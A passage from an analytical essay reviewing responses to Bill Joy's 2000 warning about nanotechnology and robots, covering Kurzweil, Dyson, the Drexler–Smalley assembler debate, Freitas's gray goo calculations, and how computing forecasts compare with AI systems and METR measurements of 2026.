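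An alarming warning may not help, either. Brown and Duguid wrote in April 2000 that people should be grateful to Joy for saying there could be trouble ahead. In the longer version, they worried that his gloom might disarm society instead of preparing it, particularly because his remedies, such as individual scientists refusing dangerous work, looked weak compared with the threat he described. They had no more evidence for this worry than for the happier story about Malthus.

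### Kurzweil's case for defence

Kurzweil argued differently. He thought sceptics underestimated long-range progress because they imagined it continuing at its present rate. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he thought self-copying nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. But he disputed Joy's belief that no defence could keep up.

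Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, a self-copying program that had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones might destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers and companies responded with protective software, which Kurzweil called an "immune system", and it had been largely effective. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks, but gave no source.

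He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, and argued that it helped his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them. Fewer people would release something lethal, and society would defend itself against it far more intensely.

Kurzweil was right about the networks, which have survived another quarter of a century of malicious software. The comparison is less helpful for lethal threats. Programmers usually get a copy of a new computer virus from already infected machines, work out how to recognise it, and send the remedy to everyone else. Owners wipe the damaged machines and restore their files from backups. This defence assumes that some victims can be sacrificed and that the defenders will survive.

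His figure of a tenth of 1% is also an average, and averages over ordinary years reveal little about the worst case. A town can go fifty years with trivial flood damage and still lie below a dam that is going to break. More effort would help the defenders, as Kurzweil said, but only if there is a workable defence to find.

Joy had answered proposals of this kind before Kurzweil published his. He feared that Drexler's nanotechnological shield would attack the biosphere, and he also quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on Ronald Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Clarke thought local defences might let only a few per cent of missiles through, but he called a shield over the whole country "nonsense". Stopping 97% of burglaries would be very good, but the same rate is little comfort against a weapon that needs to get through only once. If a defence stops 99% of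 attacks and 50 attacks come, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

Bostrom's objection to trial and error also applies to defences. Defenders normally improve by studying the attacks that got past them, but a single breach may leave no one to learn from it. This argument assumes that whatever gets through cannot be stopped afterwards. But quarantine, vaccines or distance could still stop a germ that escapes from a laboratory.

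Joy's other objection was that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He again took an example from Clarke, who suspected that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons worse than the missiles. The objection is plausible for a shield made of self-copying machines. It is much less convincing for genetic engineering, because a defence such as a sensor that detects airborne germs does not infect anybody. Joy extended the objection to that field without examining a single biological defence.

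### What exactly should people give up?

Kurzweil wrote that if he and Joy disagreed, it was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He opposed abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology because he thought patients would lose future treatments and any country that stopped would commit economic suicide. He also thought nanotechnology would arrive anyway, because many separate projects were already making things smaller for other purposes. He argued that a ban would only drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

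Kurzweil was willing to give up some narrower kinds of technology. He supported a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute that, by his account, would ask nanotechnologists not to develop physical entities that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on self-copying entities that carry their own instructions for copying. In a design that Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so a machine that lost contact with the server could not make another.

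The two rules prevent reproduction in different ways. Under the Foresight guideline, an escaped machine could not reproduce outdoors, perhaps because it needed materials or power that only a factory can provide. Under the other rule, it would lack the information to reproduce even if it found everything else it needed. Toth-Fejel also suggested designing the machine so that it could not mutate, which would keep it from evolving around the restrictions. He thought this would be fairly easy for anyone able to design a self-copying machine.

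Rules like these could do a lot to prevent accidents if designers follow them, but someone who wants a machine to spread will leave the safeguards out. Kurzweil's own warning about driving work underground also applies, although a narrow ban restricts honest researchers less and leaves more of them free to work on defences.

Kurzweil himself pointed out that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in the biological world, because every living cell carries its own instructions. He hoped that nanotechnology might one day replace DNA as the source of those instructions. Until then, the design offers no protection against engineered disease, which he expected to arrive before dangerous nanomachines. For disease he had to rely on regulators, medical countermeasures and police surveillance. He recognised that surveillance would reduce privacy, and mentioned the controversy over Carnivore, the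 FBI's system for intercepting email. Joy, who argued the opposite side, had reached much the same position when he asked for inspections of private industry.

The philosopher Max More pressed the practical objection harder in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though nuclear work is fairly easy to detect, so More doubted that anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on Joy's technologies. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that enforcing it by coercion would produce a "frightening dystopia". Like Kurzweil, he preferred fine-grained relinquishment.

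More made a strong case against relinquishment, Joy's remedy, but part of that case is also a reason to take the danger Joy described more seriously. If nobody can prevent hidden groups from working on these technologies, relinquishment fails, and so does any other safeguard that requires everyone to cooperate.

Joy's critics also tended to describe his proposal as broader than it was. He wrote of limiting "the technologies that are too dangerous" and of verifying that certain technologies within the three fields had been relinquished. He never specified which technologies should be given up, so Kurzweil could read him as proposing to abandon nanotechnology altogether.

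### Dyson's defence of free inquiry

In February 2003 The New York Review of Books published *The Future Needs Us* by Freeman Dyson, a physicist whom Joy had quoted on the lure of nuclear weapons. Dyson was reviewing *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel in which swarms of tiny robots escape a company's control. He found its details impossible. The top speed of a swimmer or flyer is roughly proportional to its length, so a robot small enough to travel through the bloodstream could fly at no more than a tenth of an inch per second, but in the book such robots chase the hero as fast as he can run. They run on solar power, and Dyson noted that something so small would catch too little sunlight to keep moving.

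Dyson still accepted the warning in *Prey*. He believed that the danger came from growing knowledge of how life works, whatever gadget a novelist might choose. That point is sound, since refuting one scenario removes only that scenario's share of the risk. Dyson also praised the novel as a credible human story about a manager who gambles to save her company, but a credible story is not evidence of how likely the disaster is.

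Dyson spent most of the essay recounting his debate with Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy took an extreme precautionary position, and the organisers had asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting, so he may not have been giving his most balanced view. Dyson said he agreed that the dangers were real, but he disagreed strongly about the remedies and accused Joy of ignoring biologists' long record of regulating themselves.

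Dyson's main example was gene splicing. When biologists learned to join pieces of DNA in the 1970s, two leading biologists, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a halt until somebody had assessed the dangers. One fear was that an experimenter might put the gene for a deadly toxin into bacteria that commonly live in people. Laboratories around the world stopped the experiments for ten months while biologists agreed on guidelines, which required physical and biological containment for risky experiments and forbade the most dangerous ones. Dyson reported that biologists had followed the guidelines ever since, and that the experiments had caused no serious health hazard in twenty-five years.

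This shows that scientists can stop work voluntarily, and that a short pause need not ruin a field. It is less clear that the guidelines prevented any harm. One would expect twenty-five years without an accident if the rules worked, but also if the experiments had never been very dangerous. The biologists' problem was also easier than Joy's, because they had to restrain people who wanted to be safe, while he was thinking about people who did not.

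Others disagreed about whether the example would transfer to new fields. The law professor Glenn Reynolds considered three ways of regulating nanotechnology: banning it, confining it to the military, or permitting civilian work under rules. He preferred the third, with modest government regulation and strong self-regulation modelled on the biologists' approach, known as Asilomar after their meeting place in California. The New Atlantis agreed that regulated civilian use was the only sensible choice, but thought his proposal probably too weak and Asilomar the wrong model.

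Dyson gave a more mixed account of biological weapons, a case Joy had called a shining example of relinquishment. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who opposed the American programme, happened to be a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger. He persuaded Kissinger that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy, and Kissinger persuaded President Nixon, who ended the programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, then violated it on a large scale until it collapsed in 1991. Dyson still thought the world far better off with the convention, because it gives governments legal grounds to act when they discover a secret programme.

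He was probably right about ordinary biological weapons, since the danger falls if half the countries that might have built an arsenal decide against it. But with a weapon that could kill everyone, it matters much more that nobody cheats. One of the treaty's main signatories cheated for nearly two decades.

Joy had meanwhile set out a more detailed programme in the *Washington Post*. He wanted scientists to take an oath, an international body to examine dangers in public, and companies to carry insurance against the harm they might cause. He also called for international control of some knowledge and for giving up the most dangerous kinds. Dyson objected to the last two proposals, which he regarded as censorship.

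Dyson quoted against them *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 speech to the English Parliament in favour of unlicensed printing. Parliament had reason to fear books, because disputes over doctrine had helped to cause wars that devastated Europe. Milton argued that the state should watch books closely and punish them after they had done harm, but not prevent their publication. He said that trying to remove the means of sin would remove just as much virtue. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

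The comparison works well for the loss of benefits. Blocking research into how germs cause disease also blocks some cures, and Kurzweil had made the same complaint about broad bans. The comparison works badly for punishment after the event, which is possible only if a parliament and a public survive the harm, as they did after the terrible wars of the seventeenth century. Dyson himself did not hold to Milton's rule in the worst cases, since he admired the biologists for forbidding their most dangerous experiments before anyone had performed them. He objected to letting governments decide which experiments to forbid.

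## What designs on paper show about self-replicating nanomachines

Biologists paused gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, but in 2000 there were no experiments on self-replicating nanomachines to pause, because nobody knew how to build them. People who feared gray goo and people who dismissed it therefore had to argue from designs and calculations. Both sides accepted that a machine that breaks a law of physics will never work. They disagreed about how much to conclude from a design that breaks no known law but that nobody can build.

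### The assembler and Drexler's arithmetic

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed a machine called an assembler, which would hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and press it against a chosen spot, where it would bond. Nanotechnologists call this mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually mix ingredients instead and let the molecules collide at random. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, does something similar to an assembler when it joins amino acids one at a time in the order that genes specify. An assembler with instructions for building assemblers could copy itself, and so could each copy.

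Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprinted the passage in which Drexler estimated how fast this would happen. He guessed that the arms, a simple computer and the other parts would come to fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. A machine that places a million atoms a second would then need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy. Starting from one machine:

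number of machines after t seconds = 2^(t/1,000)

If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2^36, or about 69 billion. If the copies could not replicate, the original machine would have made only 36 copies in that time.

People could easily miss the early growth. Freitas and Merkle described a billion-atom machine that Drexler sketched for a Stanford course in 1988. If each machine weighed that much, the 69 billion present after ten hours would weigh about a milligram in total. After another ten hours, there would be nearly 80 tonnes of them. Drexler calculated that his machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but added that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

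Drexler's arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to bacteria. The fastest-growing bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so the descendants of a single one would also outweigh the planet within two days if they never ran short of anything. In practice they use up their food, foul their surroundings and get eaten. The calculation assumes unlimited copying, so it is not evidence that anyone can build the machine or that the machine could keep copying itself outdoors.

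Drexler put his imaginary machine in a bottle of suitable chemicals. Outdoors it would have to find its own energy and raw materials, break the materials down and sort them. It might also run short of particular elements such as sulfur, which makes up 4% to 8% of existing designs on paper by weight but about 0.2% of the human body. Freitas estimated that waiting for sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Each copy would then take more than eleven hours instead of 1,000 seconds, but the machines would still reach 69 billion in about 17 days. A designer might also find a recipe that needs less sulfur.

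Drexler also assumed that every copy works. If only half of them did, the number of machines would grow by a factor of 1.5 every 1,000 seconds, and there would be about 2 million after ten hours. Reaching 69 billion would take about seven hours longer. Errors would stop the growth only if the average machine made no more than one working copy before it broke down. Inaccurate assembly could easily have that effect. If one misplaced atom ruined a billion-atom machine, about 37% of the copies would work at an error rate of one per billion placements, but only about 1 in 22,000 would work at one per 100 million. Drexler proposed redundancy, meaning spare parts that let a machine tolerate some faults.

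### How waste heat would slow gray goo

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate what would limit self-replicating nanomachines outdoors. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000), he made assumptions generous to the alarmists, supposing that the smallest workable machine might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine could convert all life on Earth into machines and sludge in about two hours.

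One obstacle he then considered is that ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so the machines would mainly consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. Another is distance, since machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to get around the world. That delay would limit an accident, but an attacker could avoid it by releasing machines at many sites. With a million evenly spaced sites, they would spread worldwide in about 40 minutes.

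Waste heat is a more serious limit. Following Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. He put the weight of all life on Earth at about 5 × 10^15 kg, so converting it would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 10^16 watts, or roughly 5% of the power that Earth receives as sunlight. The surface has to radiate the extra heat into space:

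heat from the machines + heat from sunlight = constant × T⁴

where T is the absolute temperature of the surface. Because of the fourth power, 5% more heat raises T by only a little over 1%, which is about 4 °C. If the machines did the same work in a week, the formula gives a surface temperature of about 160 °C. Water would boil, and the machines would cook their food before they could eat it.

Freitas considered 4 °C of warming to be near the threshold at which climate monitoring would detect the machines immediately. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. In one faster scenario, the average surface temperature rises to 27 °C. Heat begins to slow the machines when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter, and they need about seven more months to finish, so defenders who noticed at that point would still have nearly the whole biosphere to save.

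The 100 MJ figure is the weak point. Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed such scenarios on an internet mailing list, objected to it within weeks. Finney (2000) noted in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that, by Freitas's own figures, plants use only about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so Freitas was assuming machines less efficient than plants. He added that at 10 MJ the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. The table converts some of Freitas's results into everyday units. It gives the minimum time for the machines' final doubling. The earlier doublings that heat slows down take about as long again in total.

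| Heat released per kilogram built | If the surface averages 27 °C | If the surface averages 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Freitas anticipated the objection this figure raises, saying that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient and that early nanotechnology was unlikely to do much better than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve. This is a sensible guess about early machines, but the bottom row of the table is also consistent with the laws of physics, so anyone who takes gray goo seriously because physics permits it has to take that row seriously too.

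Finney also thought the 20-month scenario was absurd, because it has machines consuming the whole biosphere without anyone noticing. People would notice the loss of New York without measuring the temperature. His more important complaint was that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. One of Freitas's defences used about 10^21 microscopic robots to enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney observed that people able to build this would be far more advanced than the builders of goo that could not match a plant.

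Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario early, but one of his examples leaves very little time. In it, airborne machines he called gray dust run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. On his most efficient design, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and essentially all of it after 2 days. If satellites first noticed it at 1%, defenders would have about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Freitas argued that sensitive dust monitors might raise the alarm much sooner, and that growth would slow once the machines shaded one another. He also proposed sweeping the air with extremely fine nets, which would require 88 kg of defensive robots for each of a million launch sites, but nobody can build the nets or the robots.

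The study is much more convincing about accidents. Freitas argued that a machine able to digest many kinds of living matter would be very hard to design and was highly unlikely to appear by mistake. The remaining concern is deliberate attack, in which the attacker would choose the machines' efficiency and the number of release sites. Despite judging an accident so unlikely, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, infrared surveillance of the whole planet by satellite, and a long-term programme of research on defences.

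### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley, a leading supporter of nanotechnology research, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal that year. The exchange ended in December 2003 with four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

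In his "fat fingers" objection, Smalley wrote that five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in an ordinary reaction. To control the reaction, a machine would have to hold each of these atoms with its own finger, and the fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. When two molecules meet, the atoms in each are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Two experimenters, Ho and Lee, had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine tip can move individual atoms.

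In 2003 Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that the mechanical fingers Smalley had described were impossible, but argued that whole molecules would be even harder to control than single atoms because they have more atoms. Drexler's side clearly had the better case on the original objection, since Smalley had refuted a machine that nobody was proposing.

The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the arm carrying it and could not be released at the right spot. Freitas and Merkle accepted that some reactions would fail this way, but that does not mean they all would, since ribosomes routinely put amino acids in place and release them.

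Smalley then made a better argument. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires the atoms to follow a particular path through many possible arrangements. Drexler proposed choosing different molecules, positions or products whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

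This claim is about how many reactions work, which the two men could not settle by exchanging letters. An assembler that copies itself needs enough working reactions to build all its own parts. Drexler cited his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), in which he had calculated that, for well-chosen molecules, mechanical positioning could be as reliable as the switches in a computer. But nobody had tested a set of reactions that came close to building an assembler.

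The argument about enzymes was more confused. Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need Smalley's fingers. Smalley took him to mean that assemblers would use enzymes. He agreed that such assemblers could do precise chemistry, but asked where they would get the enzymes and how they would detect damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work in water and that living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. The Foresight Institute treated this reply as a concession, because Smalley now accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme.

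Drexler answered that his design had no enzymes. It was a factory, with conveyors to bring the molecules together and fixed groups of atoms beside the reaction to do what a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Smalley did not believe that dry chemistry could be so precise. He insisted that the arm would need an enzyme-like tool and that any such tool would need a liquid, which for known enzymes means water. In June 2004, the Foresight Institute posted a letter, *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, in which Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. Kurzweil later pointed to experiments in which enzymes worked in other liquids. Smalley had overstated the need for water, but an enzyme working in another liquid is very different from a robot arm building diamond in a vacuum.

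Freitas and Merkle also argued that one workable design is enough to prove a machine possible, while proving it impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Smalley had not come close to doing that, but Drexler did not have a workable design either. The science writer Steven Edwards complained that *Nanosystems* describes an arm of 4 million atoms without specifying which atoms they are or how anyone would put them together. Consistency with the known laws of physics also does not show that people will build a machine, since they will never build most of the machines those laws allow.

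Bacteria prove that microscopic replicators are possible in water. If Smalley was right that artificial ones would also need water and the materials of life, their builders would have to work within many of the limits of living things, and the danger would resemble engineered disease much more than gray goo. Gray goo as Drexler described it needs tougher machines, and the letters did not settle whether anyone could make them.

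### Two official reviews and a change of design

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They judged that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. That judgment was a reasonable basis for setting priorities, but it is a weaker claim than Smalley's, since something can be decades away and still be possible.

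A month earlier, Drexler had tried to steer the discussion away from gray goo by publishing *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology* with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision.

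A free-living replicator has to carry everything it needs in a package the size of a bacterium, including its instructions, its power supply and the equipment to find and digest food. In a factory, each small machine can stay in one place and do one job, while the factory's owner supplies power, purified chemicals and instructions. A desktop factory of this kind could still build a copy of itself, and each copy could do the same, so production could double repeatedly. But these factories could not spread on their own and consume a forest, because they depend on a supply of purified chemicals.

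If Phoenix and Drexler were right, nobody needs to build anything like gray goo to develop useful nanotechnology, and an accident becomes much less likely. Their design, like the safeguards Kurzweil favoured, does little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon. They accepted that physics allows runaway replicators. Nobody could make one with the tools of 2004, but the owner of a molecular factory would have much better tools. Drexler thought gray goo had distracted people from more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries.

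*A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council report requested by Congress, examined whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. It accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency that the systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

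Both sides' arguments depend on those unknowns. Drexler's doubling time depends on speed and error rates, Freitas's months of warning depend on energy efficiency, and Smalley's short list is a guess about the range of possible reactions. The committee's conclusion therefore weakens confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of danger, and it fits the evidence of the time better than Smalley's certainty or Drexler's.

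### Joy's twenty years

Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. The Register (2000) reported that he expected them to bring very cheap solar power and cures for cancer and the common cold. He also expected electronics to move to single-molecule components within the decade. Both forecasts failed, as chipmakers still use silicon and nobody had built an assembler by 2026, let alone one that could copy itself.

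Chemists have made progress with molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a small artificial one that moves along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. Three other chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for earlier work on molecular machines. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues described devices made of DNA that position and join smaller pieces of DNA and can copy themselves, but the experimenters have to supply the pieces and control the temperature and the ultraviolet light. All of this work uses liquids and prepared ingredients, much as Smalley would have expected, and none of these machines could gather what it needs outdoors.

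Like Joy, Freitas and Merkle expected assemblers too early. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated self-copying device, a set of blocks made in 1957, and an automatic one built from LEGO in 2002. Researchers had assembled a working amoeba by hand from the parts of others between 1970 and 1974. Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to those dates and got 2015 to 2019 as a possible arrival date for the first molecular assembler. They offered this only as a suggestion, but a single interval between two toy-like machines is almost no basis for a forecast, and no assembler had arrived by 2019.

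The absence of assemblers by 2020 is strong evidence against Joy's timetable, but much weaker evidence against the idea that someone could eventually build them. As an illustration, suppose a reader in 2000 thought it equally likely that assemblers were possible and close, possible but much harder than Joy thought, or impossible. Suppose the reader also put the chance of seeing one by 2020 at 80% in the first case, 5% in the second and zero in the third. After 2020 passed without one, Bayes' rule would lower the probability of "possible and close" from 33% to about 9%, and raise "possible but hard" to about 44% and "impossible" to about 47%. The total probability that assemblers are possible would fall only from 67% to 53%.

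The absence of an assembler is weaker evidence that one can't be built if hardly anyone was trying, as with von Neumann's self-copying machine. Freitas and Merkle wrote that the schedule depended more on budgets than on technical difficulty, and Drexler complained that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American research. But any inventor whose machine never appears can blame a lack of money, and that excuse becomes less credible over time. Laboratories have had many years to demonstrate a longer list of dry, mechanically guided reactions, which would cost far less than a complete assembler.

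Others had set later dates. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quoted, Dyson assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century, meaning by 2100. Leslie put gray goo two or three centuries away. Nothing since 2000 refutes either estimate. A later date makes the danger easier to manage, though. No laboratory has yet built even an assembler that works only on a bench with someone supplying its ingredients, and such an assembler would probably come well before a machine that gets its materials from a forest.

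## What trends in computing showed about machine intelligence

Joy had much firmer evidence for his forecast about robots than for his forecast about assemblers. Nobody had built an assembler, but computers had been getting measurably faster and cheaper for decades. Most of his critics expected this trend to continue, but they doubted that a computer as powerful as a brain would be intelligent, or that an intelligent machine would be dangerous.

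### From computing power to a robot species

The forecast needs a figure for how much computing a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. A retina picks out edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need:

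1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate is weakest where it extends from the retina to the rest of the brain. He scaled up by volume. By his own count, the retina has 100 million neurons (nerve cells) and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have given a figure 100 times smaller. He also had to assume that programmers could imitate reasoning with as little computing power as they needed to imitate edge detection. He offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess. This check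 adds little because he had no separate measurement of that efficiency.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted the connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Moravec had once used a lower estimate, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

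| Estimate | Calculations per second | When a computer would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's earlier figure, scaled up from the retina by neurons | 10^13 | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec in 1998, scaled up from the retina by volume | 10^14 | The 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil in 2001, from connections between neurons | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023, for $1,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, but the dates are close together. One reason is that computers had been improving faster in the 1990s, and both men thought their power was now doubling every year. Exponential growth also means that a mistake about the brain has little effect on the date. If power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 200 moves the date by less than eight years, because it is fewer than eight doublings. Kurzweil pointed this out, and he was right if the growth continues. Moravec argued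 that it would, because engineers had written many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limits, and progress had then sped up.

Joy assumed a slower rate. A million is about 20 doublings, so the millionfold improvement he expected by 2030 required one doubling every 18 months. Until 1999 he had thought the improvement might end around 2010, but news about molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it was then "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

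The graph of computing power supports only the claim that the hardware will arrive. It does not show whether anyone will know how to program that hardware to think, or what the resulting machine would do. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and hoped that researchers would find the software by scanning brains and copying their design. Joy admitted that in all his years of designing chips and software he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

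### Why a faster computer need not be a cleverer one

In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) argued against inferring greater machine ability from better hardware. He accepted that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but complained that software was hardly improving and that some of it was getting slower. Ten years earlier, a program had taken about an hour to index the files on his laptop. On his new laptop, which was far faster and held far more, the same job took all night.

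Part of the explanation is that the time a program needs often grows faster than the size of the problem. If the time grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer that is a million times faster can handle a problem only 1,000 times as large. If the time doubles with every item added, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more items. Lanier also blamed hard disks that had outgrown the connections to them, old code that programmers could not afford to replace, and what he called brittleness, the tendency of software to fail completely rather than gradually.

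Lanier saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". This is a strong objection to predicting the date of machine intelligence from a graph of computer speeds, but it is not a reason to think the achievements would never come. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had already improved. He also made the much stronger claim that the whole field of artificial intelligence rested on an intellectual mistake, which the slowness of his laptop does not support.

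In *One Half an Argument*, a reply published on Edge, Kurzweil accused Jaron Lanier of "engineer's pessimism." His example was the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many of them doubted that anyone could finish in 15 years. They had not allowed for how fast their tools were improving. The genome is a poor comparison, though, because everyone knew how much of it was left and that the remaining work was more of the same. In 2000 nobody could say what fraction of the software for intelligence already existed, so Kurzweil had no trend to extrapolate.

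Judging by existing machines, Brown and Duguid wrote in April 2000 that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They said that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that talking machines worked only because designers avoided most of the difficulties of human language. They expected software to complement people, since it was good at jobs people do badly and poor at anything that took judgement or initiative.

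That was a fair description of the year 2000, but Moravec attributed the lack of progress to a shortage of computing power. For decades, artificial intelligence researchers had worked on computers that managed about a million instructions a second, which on his scale was far less than the power of an insect's nervous system. When they got faster machines in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances on roads and programs began to recognise continuous speech. If he was right, the failures of earlier decades were weak evidence about what would happen once computers were fast enough.

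### How the forecasts compare with the systems of 2026

Moravec's date for the hardware held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is close to his figure, although these operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions he counted. No $1,000 machine came near Kurzweil's higher figure by 2023. Chipmakers kept the trend going without Joy's molecular electronics by making silicon chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

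The software came mostly from training large networks on enormous collections of text and images, after engineers stopped trying to write down the rules of language and vision. Moravec foresaw much of this in 1998, when he predicted that big computers at the factory would process large sets of training examples and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Kurzweil predicted that computers would read and model the world's literature during the 2010s, only a few years too early. He also thought copying the brain was the most promising route, but the engineers succeeded without a detailed brain scan.

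Lanier was right that faster chips would not be enough by themselves, because researchers also had to invent and refine ways of training networks. Those methods needed the faster chips, so the hardware trend was better evidence than he or Brown and Duguid allowed. It did not confirm anyone's estimate of the brain's computing power, though. The leading systems run in data centres on far more hardware than $1,000 will buy, and training them takes much more still.

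The systems of 2026 write and translate far better than a five-year-old or any other child, and they also write computer programs. However, they need vastly more text to learn a language than a child hears. Brown and Duguid had listed learning, language and common sense together, but engineers produced fluent language without first reproducing the way a child learns.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure this improvement in units people can understand. A system's "time horizon" is how long human programmers take to do the software tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate it would grow more than 300-fold in three years, while computing power that doubles every 18 months would grow fourfold. This is close to the opposite of what Lanier observed in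 2000.

The doubling time depends on the tasks, however. METR's previous tasks and testing software had given a doubling time of 165 days, and switching to the new ones raised its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that AI systems had about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase, so even a straight line on METR's graph would not mean that ability had grown steadily.

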